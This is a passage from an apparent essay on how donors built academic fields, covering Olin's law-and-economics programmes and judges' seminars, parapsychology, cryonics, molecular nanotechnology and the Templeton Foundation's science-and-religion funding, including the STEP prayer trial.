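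Katona and Simon had little influence before 1983, but foundation money cannot explain this, because Wanner was not yet funding anyone. Simon won the Nobel prize in 1978 and economists cited him often, but mostly for one 1955 article that came closest to their own mathematical style. He turned to cognitive science and artificial intelligence and did not build a lasting group of behavioural economists. Four research groups at Michigan connected economics and psychology in the 1950s and 1960s but largely ignored one another. The content of the newer work probably explains why economists were willing to listen. Wanner's support seems to have turned a promising collaboration into a community that could train successors, which nobody had done for Simon or Katona.

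But these causes are hard to separate, because a funder who wants mainstream acceptance has reason to back the critics whom the mainstream finds easiest to accept. Wanner's programme probably narrowed behavioural economics more than a public agency with several competing panels would have. Svorenčík and Truc note that Katona connected his work to public policy from the start, whereas the Sloan–Sage group came to policy late. Bhidé complains that the newer researchers mostly left out real uncertainty, where people don't know the odds or even what they will want later, and that the psychology in behavioural finance was often thin.

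### Henry Manne's seminars

Lawyers traditionally argued about justice, rights and blame. Scholars who take the economic approach instead ask what a legal rule will make people do, and at what cost. In this view, for example, a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss the accident would cause, *L* (*B* < *PL*).

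Law and economics developed at the University of Chicago. Aaron Director, one of its founders, came there with Volker Fund money arranged by the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. Ronald Coase's 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost" and Richard Posner's 1973 textbook then gave the field its main ideas. Henry Manne, a law professor, did most of the organising. At the University of Rochester he ran summer courses that taught law professors enough microeconomics to use in their own research. In 1973 he turned down an offer from Yale and went to Miami, where he could set up a Law and Economics Center and run it as he liked. The Olin Foundation gave the centre $100,000 in 1974, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*, an admiring account from an association of donors.

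Manne also raised money from eleven large corporations. He wrote to them stressing what economics could do for antitrust law, and each sent $10,000. Some of the money was for fellowships that sent people trained in economics to law school. Muehlhauser (2017) reports in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* that 16 of the 33 Olin fellows went into academia, mostly in law schools. He wrote it for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted lessons for its own field-building. Some of the 16 would have become academics anyway, since few people study law after economics without an interest in research.

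From 1976, Manne's centre paid for federal judges and their families to stay at a beach resort while the judges took a two-week economics course. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including the future Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Manne admitted judges on a first-come, first-served basis to avoid the charge that he was targeting them on behalf of particular contributors. Newspapers were still suspicious, and the *Washington Post* reported in a 1980 headline that big corporations were bankrolling seminars for judges.

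Teles (2008) argues that the courses helped law and economics become respectable among academics too, because law professors could no longer treat the ideas as crazy if judges took them seriously. His history, *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, draws on the archives of the Olin Foundation and Manne's centre.

### Olin at the elite law schools

In the early 1980s the Olin Foundation began to support programmes at the most prestigious law schools, a different strategy from Manne's. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989 Olin funded Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto. Muehlhauser counts at least $4.45 million from Olin and other conservative foundations for law and economics between 1985 and 1989. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*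 puts Olin's own total at more than $68 million from 1977 to 2002. That is at least eight times what Russell Sage spent on behavioural economics over a similar period.

Manne moved his centre to Emory and then to George Mason University, where he became dean of the law school and remade it around economics. *Fabians and Gramscians in law and economics* (Farrell, 2009) contrasts that openly libertarian institution with Olin's programmes, which operated inside schools without that commitment. The difference matters a great deal for academic legitimacy, because a researcher at Berkeley or Yale had to persuade colleagues who disliked the donor's politics, while a dean who builds a school around a point of view can hire people who already share it.

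### What happened to the judges

In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) estimated how Manne's course changed judges' decisions. They combined attendance records with about 200,000 federal appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million district court criminal sentences.

Judges who signed up may have differed from those who did not, so the main analysis includes only judges who attended at some point. It compares the change in each judge's decisions after the course with changes among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Courts generally assign cases at random, so graduates are unlikely to have heard different kinds of cases from their colleagues. The course was oversubscribed from 1977 until the late 1980s, so exactly when a judge got a place depended partly on the queue.

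| Outcome | Change after attending | Main reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economics language in appeal opinions | Up 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.5 in the early years | No clear long-run effect |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | In some versions, judges were already moving this way before the course |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up 30 percentage points within six years | Only 5% of cases have hand-coded votes, and other estimates are much smaller |
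| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up about 6 percentage points | The analysis cannot rule out an earlier trend |
| Length of sentence | Up about 20% | Sensitive to the choice of statistical model |

The pattern fits what the judges heard. Early law-and-economics scholars were especially critical of labour and environmental regulation. Prison sentences rose less for drug offences than for other crimes, and Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, used to begin with the case for legalising drugs. Ash and colleagues found no clear change in how conservatively judges voted on non-economic issues. However, votes against agencies had already shifted before the course, which is a problem because judges who were becoming more sceptical of regulation may have been keener to attend. This early shift disappears in some versions of the analysis, but Ash and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot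 rule out this explanation.

They also estimate that the course could account for 10% of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply a 5-point effect on conservative voting by the 40% of appeal judges who attended, which gives 2 points of the 20-point rise. They took the 5 points from the low end of their results to be cautious, but the estimate is imprecise. An earlier draft, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Law and Economics* (2018), attributed 28–42% of the rise to the course, so the figure depends on which version of the study is cited.

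Ash and colleagues suggest that judges found economics persuasive because the lecturers were serious scholars with reputations to protect. The course included liberals such as Paul Samuelson, and Manne did not simply tell judges how to rule. But the balance was partly for show. George Priest, who often taught on the course, recalled that Manne gave the liberals topics far from their usual subjects, and said that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous".

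### Whether Olin bought an ideology

Olin had political aims. Teles, quoted in Mayeux's *Three Ways of Explaining the Rise of "Law and Economics"* (2014), writes that the conservative foundations valued the field both for offering "a powerful critique of state intervention in the economy" and for giving them a way into elite law schools. The donors' admirers and critics agree that the money was decisive. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus* calls it "highly doubtful" that the scholarship would have taken root as it did without Olin, though the Roundtable is an association of donors and has reason to believe that donations matter this much.

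The ideas were already promising before Olin spent much money on them. Coase's article was famous, and Posner was applying economics to one branch of law after another. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that people like Posner would spend six weeks on family law and announce that everyone in it was "100 percent wrong", and that the specialists would reply that they were only 80% wrong. Baird said he got tenure by pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow, and that a major law review once accepted an article within four days of his having the idea. Students edit most American law reviews, so quick acceptance there is weaker evidence than it would be in economics. Even so, economists had plenty to contribute to a field where such simple points were new, regardless of who funded their work.

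Conservative donors also failed with other legal projects in the same period. They backed regional public-interest law firms, which depended on local businessmen who dropped their free-market principles when a regulation favoured them. Despite similar funding and politics, those firms did much worse than law and economics until the donors rethought their approach around 1980. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, draws from Teles the lesson that legal change needs a supply of trained people as well as demand for reform. Somin's paper appeared in the working-paper series of George Mason's law school, Manne's old institution, but the comparison of projects supports him.

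Mayeux compares Teles's account with two others. The historian Daniel Rodgers thinks law and economics was part of a much wider enthusiasm for markets after the economic turmoil of the 1970s, and that outside funders cannot fully explain its boom. The legal scholar Brad Snyder describes a generation of young professors, including Posner, who rebelled against their teachers' belief in judicial restraint. Mayeux suggests that the rebellion gave them a reason to look for something new, the enthusiasm for markets made economics attractive, and Manne and his donors brought in everyone else. Teles describes organisers who learned by trial and error rather than following a master plan, and Manne eventually fell out with the Olin Foundation. But Teles doubts that anyone else would have built what Manne did.

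The Olin Foundation's money brought economists into law schools sooner and in greater numbers, but the charge that it bought an ideology there is mostly wrong. The economists' colleagues could argue back, and people with quite different politics found the method useful. As law and economics became mainstream, it became more mathematical and moderate liberals came to dominate it, according to a discussion of Teles's book on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

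The charge is more convincing for the judges. They spent two weeks on a curriculum that emphasised the free-market economics of the 1970s, and most had no training to challenge it. If Ash and colleagues are right, the course changed how the judges ruled, whatever academics later decided about the ideas.

The Olin Foundation spent all its money and closed in 2005, leaving endowed centres at several leading law schools. Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008) reported that the Kauffman Foundation, which promotes entrepreneurship, had announced an initial $10 million in 2008 for research on law and economic growth. Of this, $2.8 million was for researchers at eight law schools, including Yale, Harvard, Stanford and Columbia, all of which had already received Olin money, and $2.2 million was for young assistant professors. By then these schools had their own faculty trained in economics, who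 could teach the next generation without a grant from either foundation.

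## Parapsychology, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology: donor support without acceptance

Parapsychology, the study of telepathy and other alleged psychic powers, has been pursued in universities since the 1930s, with support from rich donors for much of that time, but it has never won the respect given to the field of law and economics. Cryonics is the practice of freezing dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build things atom by atom. Neither became as established in universities as parapsychology. According to Muehlhauser, philanthropists largely kept these two fields going while scientists in neighbouring disciplines tried to exclude the fields' advocates.

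### Parapsychology's university posts

Joseph Banks Rhine, a botanist by training, began testing people for extrasensory perception at Duke University in North Carolina in the early 1930s. His subjects guessed the symbols on hidden cards, so he could compare their scores with those expected by chance. His 1934 book *Extrasensory Perception* made the term widely known. He started the *Journal of Parapsychology* in 1937, and in 1957 he prompted his colleagues to form a professional society, the Parapsychological Association.

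Donors paid for several later university bases for parapsychology. At the University of Virginia, the psychiatrist Ian Stevenson studied more than 2,000 cases of people who seemed to remember past lives. A New York foundation financed his first trip to India, and a large bequest from Chester Carlson, the inventor of xerography, supported his research division, according to The Cavalier Daily (2000). Stevenson chaired the psychiatry department when he founded the division in 1967, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Division of Perceptual Studies (DOPS)*, an article by psychical researchers. The division still depends on gifts, including a $1 million estate gift for early-career researchers that it announced in *DOPS Receives $1 Million Gift to Support Survival Research* (2024).

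Robert Jahn, an expert on jet propulsion and a dean of engineering at Princeton, opened a laboratory there in 1979 to test whether thoughts could influence machines. He raised more than $10 million in private gifts over 28 years, according to The New York Times' *A Princeton Lab on ESP Plans to Close Its Doors* (2007). His friend James McDonnell, a founder of the McDonnell Douglas aircraft company, was the first and most generous donor.

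The writer Arthur Koestler left $700,000 for a chair of parapsychology at the University of Edinburgh. Robert Morris took it up in 1985, when he was one of two professors of parapsychology in the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Holds Special Chair in Parapsychology*. His unit came closer to being a normal academic unit than the others did. Watt (2006), in *20 years at the Koestler Parapsychology Unit*, counts 30 doctorates under Morris, and several of his students and staff started research groups in other British psychology departments. Watt belonged to the unit and so is not an independent source, but the posts and doctorates are easy to check.

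However, Morris defined his subject to include "what's not psychic but looks like it", such as coincidence, faulty memory and fraud. His unit studied how fake psychics misdirect attention, and found that believers remembered fewer of the details that would have exposed a metal-bending trick. A psychology department could hire someone with that training without taking telepathy seriously. Some of the unit's success therefore came from acceptance of the psychology of belief and deception, not of psychic powers.

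### Results that sceptics could not repeat

Psychologists tried to repeat Rhine's experiments soon after he published them. W. S. Cox ran 25,064 card trials with 132 subjects at Princeton in 1936 and found no evidence of extrasensory perception. Several other departments also failed to reproduce Rhine's results. The psychologist James Alcock concluded in *Parapsychology* that more than a century of formal research had produced no reliable demonstration of a psychic effect.

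In the experiments by Jahn's group, a volunteer sat in front of a box that flashed random numbers just above and below 100 and tried to raise or lower them by thought. After thousands of repetitions, the group concluded that people could alter the output by the equivalent of about two or three coin flips in every 10,000. An effect this small takes an enormous number of trials to detect, and a very slight bias in the equipment or the records could produce the same result. Expert panels looked for irregularities but did not find enough to stop the work.

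Prominent journals turned the papers down, and one editor told Jahn that he would consider a paper if Jahn could send it by telepathy. Brenda Dunne, who managed the laboratory, asked The New York Times, "how do you get peer review when you don't have peers?" The laboratory's finances eased this problem, because Jahn did not need a public grant panel's approval. Most of his group's more than 60 reports appeared in the journal of a society in which he and Dunne were officers. A physicist and an electrical engineer joined the project, but none of Princeton's roughly 700 professors did.

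The Edinburgh unit used a better design, the ganzfeld experiment. One person watches a randomly chosen video clip. Another relaxes in a separate soundproofed room, wearing translucent eye-shields and listening to white noise, and describes whatever comes to mind. The second person then tries to pick the clip from a set of four. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so a consistently higher rate would need explaining.

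In other experiments, Watt trained strong believers and strong disbelievers in the paranormal to run the same psychic task. Participants scored above chance overall, but the whole effect came from the sessions that believers ran. Watt ruled out ordinary cues between experimenters and participants, and raised the possibility that the experimenters' psychic powers had influenced the results. If that were true, a sceptic could never confirm the effect, whereas preference reversals in behavioural economics had appeared even when sceptics ran the experiment.

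### Wheeler's call for expulsion

In 1969 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) accepted the Parapsychological Association as an affiliate. The anthropologist Margaret Mead had pressed for it. The physicist John Wheeler, who was on the AAAS board, voted against the affiliation.

Ten years later Wheeler went to the AAAS annual meeting to speak about quantum mechanics and found three parapsychologists on his panel. Other parapsychologists had annoyed him by citing his ideas about measurement in support of their own. He asked the association to reverse its decision, and The New York Review of Books printed his appeal in May 1979 with an introduction by Martin Gardner, a prominent critic of pseudoscience.

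Wheeler argued that every real science has hundreds of firm results and that parapsychologists should have to supply one, two or three "battle-tested findings" to remain affiliated. He also listed the physicist Irving Langmuir's symptoms of "pathological science", such as effects that always stay close to the limit of detection. Langmuir's own examples included mitogenetic rays, which Weaver's programme had funded. Defenders of the research replied in The New York Review of Books that more experiments should settle the question. They cited a psychic who had supposedly changed the hardness of a metal bar, an effect they considered easy to detect.

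Wheeler objected that affiliation with the AAAS gave parapsychology's fundraising "an air of legitimacy", though he did not want to stop anyone from doing the research or raising money for it. He put the field's American funding at $1 million to $20 million a year, a very rough estimate based on about 200 active researchers at an average cost of $20,000 each. The AAAS did not expel the parapsychologists, who were still affiliated in 2019. Fifty years of affiliation did little for their standing, probably because a vote by the council of a general society does not oblige any psychologist or physicist to use their results.

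### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

Robert Ettinger, who taught physics and mathematics at a Michigan college, proposed cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality*, which Doubleday published in 1964. The book made him a celebrity, and enthusiasts soon formed societies to carry out the idea. Once a member is legally dead, a team fills the blood vessels with protective chemicals, cools the body gradually to −196°C and stores it in liquid nitrogen.

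Cryonicists accept that preservation does damage that nobody can yet repair. They are betting that enough of the brain's structure survives and that future technology will be able to restore it. In *The case for cryonics*, Moen (2015) argues that cryonics has a "small, yet non-negligible" chance of success, relying partly on the prospect of nanorobots that could do the repairs.

Cryobiologists, who study the effects of low temperatures on living things, were the obvious allies of cryonics. *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991) describes how they became its enemies instead. Mike Darwin was a leading cryonicist who called himself one of the war's "generals" and warned readers about his bias. By his account, relations were quite good at first. In 1968 Arthur Rowe, later one of the sternest critics of cryonics, gave practical advice by telephone on how to freeze a man who had just died. John Baust took research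 money from two Texas millionaires who supported cryonics. Armand Karow accepted a grant from the Cryonics Society of New York and wrote a column for its newsletter.

By about 1970 colleagues had pressed the cryobiologists on the movement's scientific advisory council to resign. Darwin describes a series of harsher measures after that:

- In the late 1970s the president of the Society for Cryobiology threatened to organise a boycott of the company that made storage vessels for cryonicists, which then stopped supplying them.
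- In 1980 a cryobiologist urged California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonics organisations and shut them down.
- In 1982 the society's members voted overwhelmingly for a bylaw that let its governors refuse or expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead "in anticipation of their reanimation".
- In 1985 the society's board refused to publish two abstracts by cryonicists on subjects unrelated to cryonics, including replacing dogs' blood and cooling them, because publication "would be detrimental to the Society".

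The evidence for these steps varies. Darwin quotes the bylaw, the board's minutes and the letter to the regulator, but his source for the boycott was a manager who wanted to remain anonymous. He also writes that a supervisor threatened to dismiss a well-known researcher for associating with cryonicists, without naming either person. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016) is a sociological history by an outsider, but it also depends on archives that cryonicists control, including Darwin's. Much less evidence comes from the cryobiologists, apart from letters that their opponents chose to reproduce.

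Darwin attributes the hostility partly to envy. The organ researcher David Pegg complained that journalists ignored his serious work in favour of the "macabre lunacy" of the body freezers. Some cryobiologists also disliked the goal itself, apart from any doubts about the evidence. Harold Meryman, a president of the society, wrote in 1978 that he found the idea of freezing humans "deeply disturbing".

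But cryobiologists also had good reasons to keep their distance. In 1979, nine bodies abandoned by the Cryonics Society of California were found thawed and decomposed in a crypt at Chatsworth. The bylaw followed three years later. The public often confused cryobiologists with cryonicists, so a scandal in cryonics could easily hurt both.

Earlier funding might have changed the outcome. Veterans of the cryonics movement told Darwin that they could have had cryobiologists' support, or at least their silence, if the movement had been able to pay for enough mainstream research. In 1974 the cryobiologist Jerome Sherman offered to evaluate and improve the freezing methods, but the cryonicists could not afford the project. By 1991 the movement had some extremely rich supporters, but by then associating with cryonics could damage a cryobiologist's career.

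The society removed the bylaw in December 2017. In a 2018 statement, it called cryonics "an act of speculation or hope, not science", but treated choosing it as a personal matter. The cryonicists' magazine, Cryonics (2018), reported on its cover that the society was "no longer openly hostile".

### Drexler's assemblers

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced molecular nanotechnology to a wide audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined assemblers, tiny machines that would guide chemical reactions by positioning molecules precisely. They could bond atoms into almost any stable structure, including more assemblers. Drexler expected huge benefits in medicine and manufacturing, but also discussed the danger of "gray goo", a mass of self-copying machines that nobody can stop. His technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), drew on his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute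 of Technology.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. He reasoned that a machine could control a reaction only by controlling all the atoms around the reaction site, which would take many tiny fingers. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release what they held.

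Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He said they would bring reactive molecules together, much as enzymes do, and that living cells prove molecular machines can build complicated things. Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that the chemistry of living things cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would position molecules mechanically and would not need water. *Chemical & Engineering News* published this last exchange in December 2003. The two men also accused each other of endangering public support for nanotechnology. Neither had an experiment that could settle whether an assembler would work.

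By then the US government was spending heavily on a broader kind of nanotechnology. Bill Clinton's administration launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and George W. Bush signed an act that gave it a basis in law in December 2003. (Muehlhauser mistakenly says Bush created the initiative in 2003.) Muehlhauser reports that Drexler, who had helped make the word "nanotechnology" famous, was largely left out, and that his ideas lost to more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is most of what people now call nanotechnology. Other scientists won the grants. Smalley's own work on carbon molecules was the kind of research that benefited, though this doesn't make his objections wrong.

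### Bad tactics or weak claims

Muehlhauser, who wanted lessons for grants on risks from AI, noticed that advocates of both cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had sought public attention before doing much technical work. This irritated scientists in neighboring fields, some of whom wrongly assumed that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates were also dismissive of these scientists, who were their most natural recruits and allies. Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether any of this made much difference, because doubts about feasibility might be enough to explain the two fields' slow growth.

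Cryonicists insisted on using their procedure before anyone had shown that it could work, and this explains cryobiologists' rejection of cryonics better than disdain for established specialists or early publicity does. Several cryobiologists said they would have no quarrel with cryonics if its advocates stopped freezing people and funded basic research instead. Darwin compares cryonics with the patients' groups that paid for research on spinal cord repair when most doctors thought it hopeless. Researchers welcomed those groups, which were not asking anyone to undergo an unproven treatment. Disdain alone does not usually keep a field from gaining acceptance. Law and economics, for example, prospered despite Posner's scorn for specialists in family law. Early publicity also fits the timing poorly, since cryobiologists were still helping cryonicists four years after Ettinger's book.

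Parapsychology is the best evidence that weak claims hinder a field's acceptance more than its tactics do. Rhine and Morris built their field inside universities, with statistics, journals and doctoral students, and even sceptics respected Morris. This helped some of Morris's students get jobs but did not persuade many psychologists that telepathy exists. Tactics and reputation can still harm a field independently. If Darwin is right about the abstracts in 1985, the society rejected competent work because of who had done it, and the weak evidence for cryonics cannot explain that decision.

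A strong result that sceptics could reproduce would help separate the two explanations. For parapsychology, it might be a ganzfeld success rate well above 25% in sceptics' laboratories. For cryonics, it might be a mammal's brain that works again after storage in liquid nitrogen. If scientists in neighbouring fields still refused to consider the evidence, hostility would be the better explanation. Darwin predicted a similar reaction in 1991, writing that success in freezing and reviving organs would only make cryobiologists more aggressive.

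For molecular nanotechnology, the result would be either a machine that builds a useful structure by positioning molecules or a demonstration that the reactions it needs cannot work. It would also help to know whether chemists judge the same design more favorably when it comes from someone with no connection to Drexler. Muehlhauser wrote in 2017 that the field had still not attracted significant funding or scientific attention, so the lack of an assembler is weaker evidence against Drexler than the lack of a repeatable experiment is against parapsychologists, who have been looking for one since the 1930s.

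## Templeton builds the field of science and religion, 1972–2009

While parapsychologists were struggling to get other scientists to take their experiments seriously, the investor John Templeton began paying for broader research into spiritual matters. Templeton (1912–2008) grew up in Tennessee, studied economics at Yale and law at Oxford, and made a fortune by picking shares around the world. The academic study of science and religion predated his funding, and scholars often date it to Ian Barbour's 1966 book *Issues in Science and Religion*. But by 2010 his foundation was giving away about $70 million a year, according to Nathan Schneider's profile of it that year for Type Investigations. Most of the money went to work connected with science and religion, and no other funder in the area could match it.

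### What Templeton wanted

By the 1960s Templeton felt that work had squeezed religion out of his life. Many of his educated friends ignored religion or thought it obsolete. *From Soul Science to Spiritual Information* (Jordan, 2022) traces Templeton's writings on science over the following decades. He believed that science had advanced rapidly while religion had made no progress. He wanted religion to advance too, with new discoveries and with believers who would revise their ideas of God. He also saw an opportunity in religion's low standing, since his rule as an investor was to buy where the public was most pessimistic.

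In *The Humble Approach* (1981), Templeton proposed experiments and statistical studies of "spiritual laws", though he accepted that few of the studies might produce verifiable truth. By the late 1990s he was calling the results he hoped for "spiritual information". He later defined this as religious concepts that had proved beneficial, and listed love, prayer, humility and thrift among the subjects to study.

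A psychologist can study whether forgiveness is good for people without believing in God. But Templeton also thought that physicists and astronomers were already learning about God, because he saw the universe as an outward expression of God. Jordan (2024), in *The Theological Significance of the History of Science*, traces this view to the Unity School of Christianity, a movement Templeton knew from childhood through his mother. Templeton wrote as though physics had led him to it. He argued that Newton's clockwork universe had suggested a distant God, while the less predictable universe of quantum theory suggested one who was closely involved. But Jordan thinks Templeton's existing beliefs shaped how he read the history of science. One of Templeton's charities paid for the article, though a donor would be unlikely to ask for this conclusion.

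### A prize, then a foundation

Templeton set up a prize for progress in religion in 1972. He thought the Nobel Prizes had overlooked spirituality, so he made his prize worth more than a Nobel. Mother Teresa was the first winner, in 1973, and the evangelist Billy Graham was another early winner. In 2004 the organisers removed the word "religion" from the prize's name. *Questioning the Integrity of the John Templeton Foundation* (Bains, 2011) lists seven winners from then until 2010, of whom six were scientists and one was a philosopher.

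The John Templeton Foundation followed in 1987. In a 1995 memo, Templeton said its main purpose was to encourage "the top 1/10 of 1% of people", and through them everyone else, to believe in progress in spiritual information. The Olin Foundation had made a similar bet on elite law schools. Charles Harper, a planetary scientist who had also studied theology, became executive director in 1996 and turned Templeton's ideas into programmes that scientists might find credible:

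- From 1998, the Humble Approach Initiative brought eminent scientists and other scholars together for small seminars on subjects such as whether there is more than one universe.
- The foundation gave $8.2 million in 2001 for an Institute for Research on Unlimited Love, meaning altruism and compassion, at Case Western Reserve University. It gave Duke University $9.8 million over eight years for a centre on spirituality and health, and Oxford £1 million for a centre that would study, among other things, how faith affects pain.
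- Journalists could spend time at Cambridge learning about science and religion. The science writer John Horgan received $15,000 on top of his expenses, which made the offer hard to turn down, according to *The Templeton Foundation*, a post on the physicist Peter Woit's blog.
- The National Institute for Healthcare Research, a private organisation despite its official-sounding name, promoted the idea that religion is good for health.

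The healthcare institute, which the psychiatrist David Larson ran with Templeton money, was closer to a publicity office than a research centre. According to *Hold the Prayers* (Silk 2006), it might receive a $20,000 grant to place articles in popular magazines, paid in instalments of $2,000 for each article placed.

Jordan reports that the field gained chairs, research centres, graduate programmes and specialist journals over these decades. He cites Clayton, who attributes the field's expansion in the 1990s directly to Templeton's philanthropies. It is impossible to work out how many of the posts depended on Templeton. The foundation reports that it had given away $2.13 billion by the end of 2022, but it does not report how much went to science and religion.

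### Would it have happened anyway?

The clearest figures are for research on forgiveness. According to Type Investigations, psychology journals published fewer than 50 articles a year on the subject before the foundation began funding research on it in 1997, more than 100 in 2000 and nearly 250 in 2008. One grant, to Virginia Commonwealth University in 1999, was worth $4.6 million.

The timing suggests that the money helped, because the number of articles doubled in about three years and then grew more slowly. But psychologists were publishing more on most topics in this period, and the figures include no comparison with a related topic, such as anger or revenge, that had no special funder. They also don't show how many of the authors had Templeton grants. The growth after 2000 is especially hard to attribute to the money, since a topic that already has a literature and referees tends to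 attract researchers without a donor's help.

The figures for medicine suggest a larger change but are weaker evidence. In the early 1990s, at most a handful of American medical schools offered courses on religion. By 2010, three-quarters had brought spirituality into their curriculums, according to Christina Puchalski of the George Washington Institute for Spirituality and Health, which Templeton funded. A couple of lectures could be enough for a school to count in the 2010 figure, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. The US government also spent more than $2.3 million on prayer research between 2000 and early 2006, according to a New York Times report quoted by Abrahams (2006). Some of this work might have gone ahead without Templeton, although his foundation's publicity may have helped create the government's interest.

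The career of Margaret Poloma, a tenured sociologist at the University of Akron, shows the foundation's influence. She wanted to study prayer and divine love, and felt at odds with her discipline. At a Templeton conference in 1995 she met the bioethicist Stephen Post, and they began receiving grants. By 2007 she was helping to distribute $2.3 million of Templeton's money for a new "science of Godly Love". Anthea Butler, a historian of Pentecostalism at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that nobody in her field could work out what the call for proposals meant, but many people applied anyway. She said Poloma had gone from outsider to "someone with tons of money who can set the terms of discussion".

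### The prayer trial

Templeton wanted researchers to investigate spiritual matters with statistics. The largest attempt was the Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP), led by the Harvard cardiologist Herbert Benson. Intercessory prayer is prayer on behalf of someone else. Two earlier trials with heart patients had reported that it helped, and two had found no effect. Critics faulted the methods of the positive trials, and the negative ones were too small to settle the question. STEP cost $2.4 million, most of it from Templeton, according to The Seattle Times' *Study* (2006).

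*Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)* (Benson, Dusek and colleagues, 2006) enrolled 1,802 patients awaiting coronary bypass surgery at six American hospitals between January 1998 and November 2000. Another 1,493 eligible patients declined. A third of the participants learned from a sealed envelope that strangers would pray for them, and the rest learned that strangers might or might not. The researchers then arranged prayers for a randomly chosen half of this second group.

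Two Catholic communities and Silent Unity, the prayer ministry of the movement Templeton's mother followed, received each patient's first name and last initial by fax. They prayed for 14 days, starting the night before the operation, and added a set phrase asking for a quick recovery with no complications. Neither the nurses who recorded complications over the next 30 days nor the auditors who checked every record knew which group a patient was in. An independent board monitored the trial.

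Benson's team expected prayer to help, and expected knowing about it to help even more.

| Group | Patients | Predicted complication rate | Actual complication rate | Major events | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure, not prayed for | 597 | 50% | 51% | 13% | 14 |
| Unsure, prayed for | 604 | 40% | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| Certain, prayed for | 601 | 30% | 59% | 14% | 13 |

Among the patients who were unsure whether they were being prayed for, those who received prayers were 1.02 times as likely to have a complication as those who did not (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.15). This result leaves room for a small benefit, but not the large one the team had predicted. The unsure patients who received prayers also had a higher rate of major events, but this was probably chance, since patients who knew they were being prayed for had hardly more major events than those who received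 no prayers.

Patients who were certain they were being prayed for did worse than those who were unsure (relative risk 1.14, *P* = 0.025). The *P* value was right at the threshold the team had set for its two main comparisons. Irregular heartbeats accounted for much of the difference. Some of the researchers suggested to reporters that being told about the prayers had given patients "performance anxiety" or made them fear that their doctors expected the worst.

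At least 95% of patients in each group expected friends, relatives or fellow worshippers to pray for them, so the trial tested the effect of extra prayers from strangers rather than comparing prayer with no prayer. The strangers also knew much less about each patient than they were used to knowing about the people they prayed for.

Silk doubts the outcome pleased the foundation, and he took its decision to put the study on its website as a sign that it was maturing. The donor paid for a fair test of something its founder cared about and then publicised an unwelcome result, which is real evidence of independence. But the result would have been hard to suppress, because *Study of the therapeutic effects of intercessory prayer (STEP)* (Dusek, Sherwood and colleagues, 2002) had already described the design, six hospitals had taken part, and the monitoring board had seen interim results.

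The null result was also less unwelcome than it may seem. David Myers, a psychologist, Christian and Templeton trustee, recalls in *Arm Twisting With the Almighty* that in 1997 he put on record a prediction that STEP would find no effect. He did not believe in a God who withholds care until enough people ask for it, so he could accept a null result without giving up his faith.

The sharpest expert criticism came in an editorial in the journal that had published the trial. In *From efficacy to safety concerns*, Krucoff, Crater and Lee (2006) objected that Benson's team had treated the extra complications as possibly due to chance, and asked whether the team would have been so quick to say this about a benefit. Mitchell Krucoff belonged to the Duke centre that Templeton was funding, but he still criticised the foundation's best-known trial. The bias he suspected could have come from Benson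 himself rather than from the foundation. Silk notes that in 1998 Benson had told a reporter he thought prayer worked through an unknown energy passing between brains, a hypothesis from parapsychology.

The foundation later turned to how prayer affects the people who pray. The philosopher Stephen Law (2017) noted that its announcement of one such project described tests of whether prayer helps the people prayed for as a scientific and theological "dead end". He objected that scientists can investigate that question and had done so with Templeton's money. After STEP and several other failures, there was a good case for spending the money elsewhere, but it is less reasonable to describe a claim that failed its test as one that science can't address.

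Few of the foundation's projects could fail as clearly as STEP did. A seminar on whether the universe has a purpose, for example, will not produce a null result. One honest trial is therefore weak evidence of whether the rest of the programme was independent.

### Intelligent design

Some of the foundation's early grants did lasting harm to its reputation. It supported book projects by William Dembski and Guillermo Gonzalez, who argued for intelligent design, the claim that nature shows evidence of a designer that science ought to recognise. According to Type Investigations, both were affiliated with the Discovery Institute, the movement's main organisation, when they received the money. Gonzalez's grant came from a programme on cosmology and fine-tuning, the apparent adjustment of nature's forces to permit life. Templeton himself saw that adjustment as the work of a "great Designer", so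 it is not surprising that advocates of intelligent design applied.

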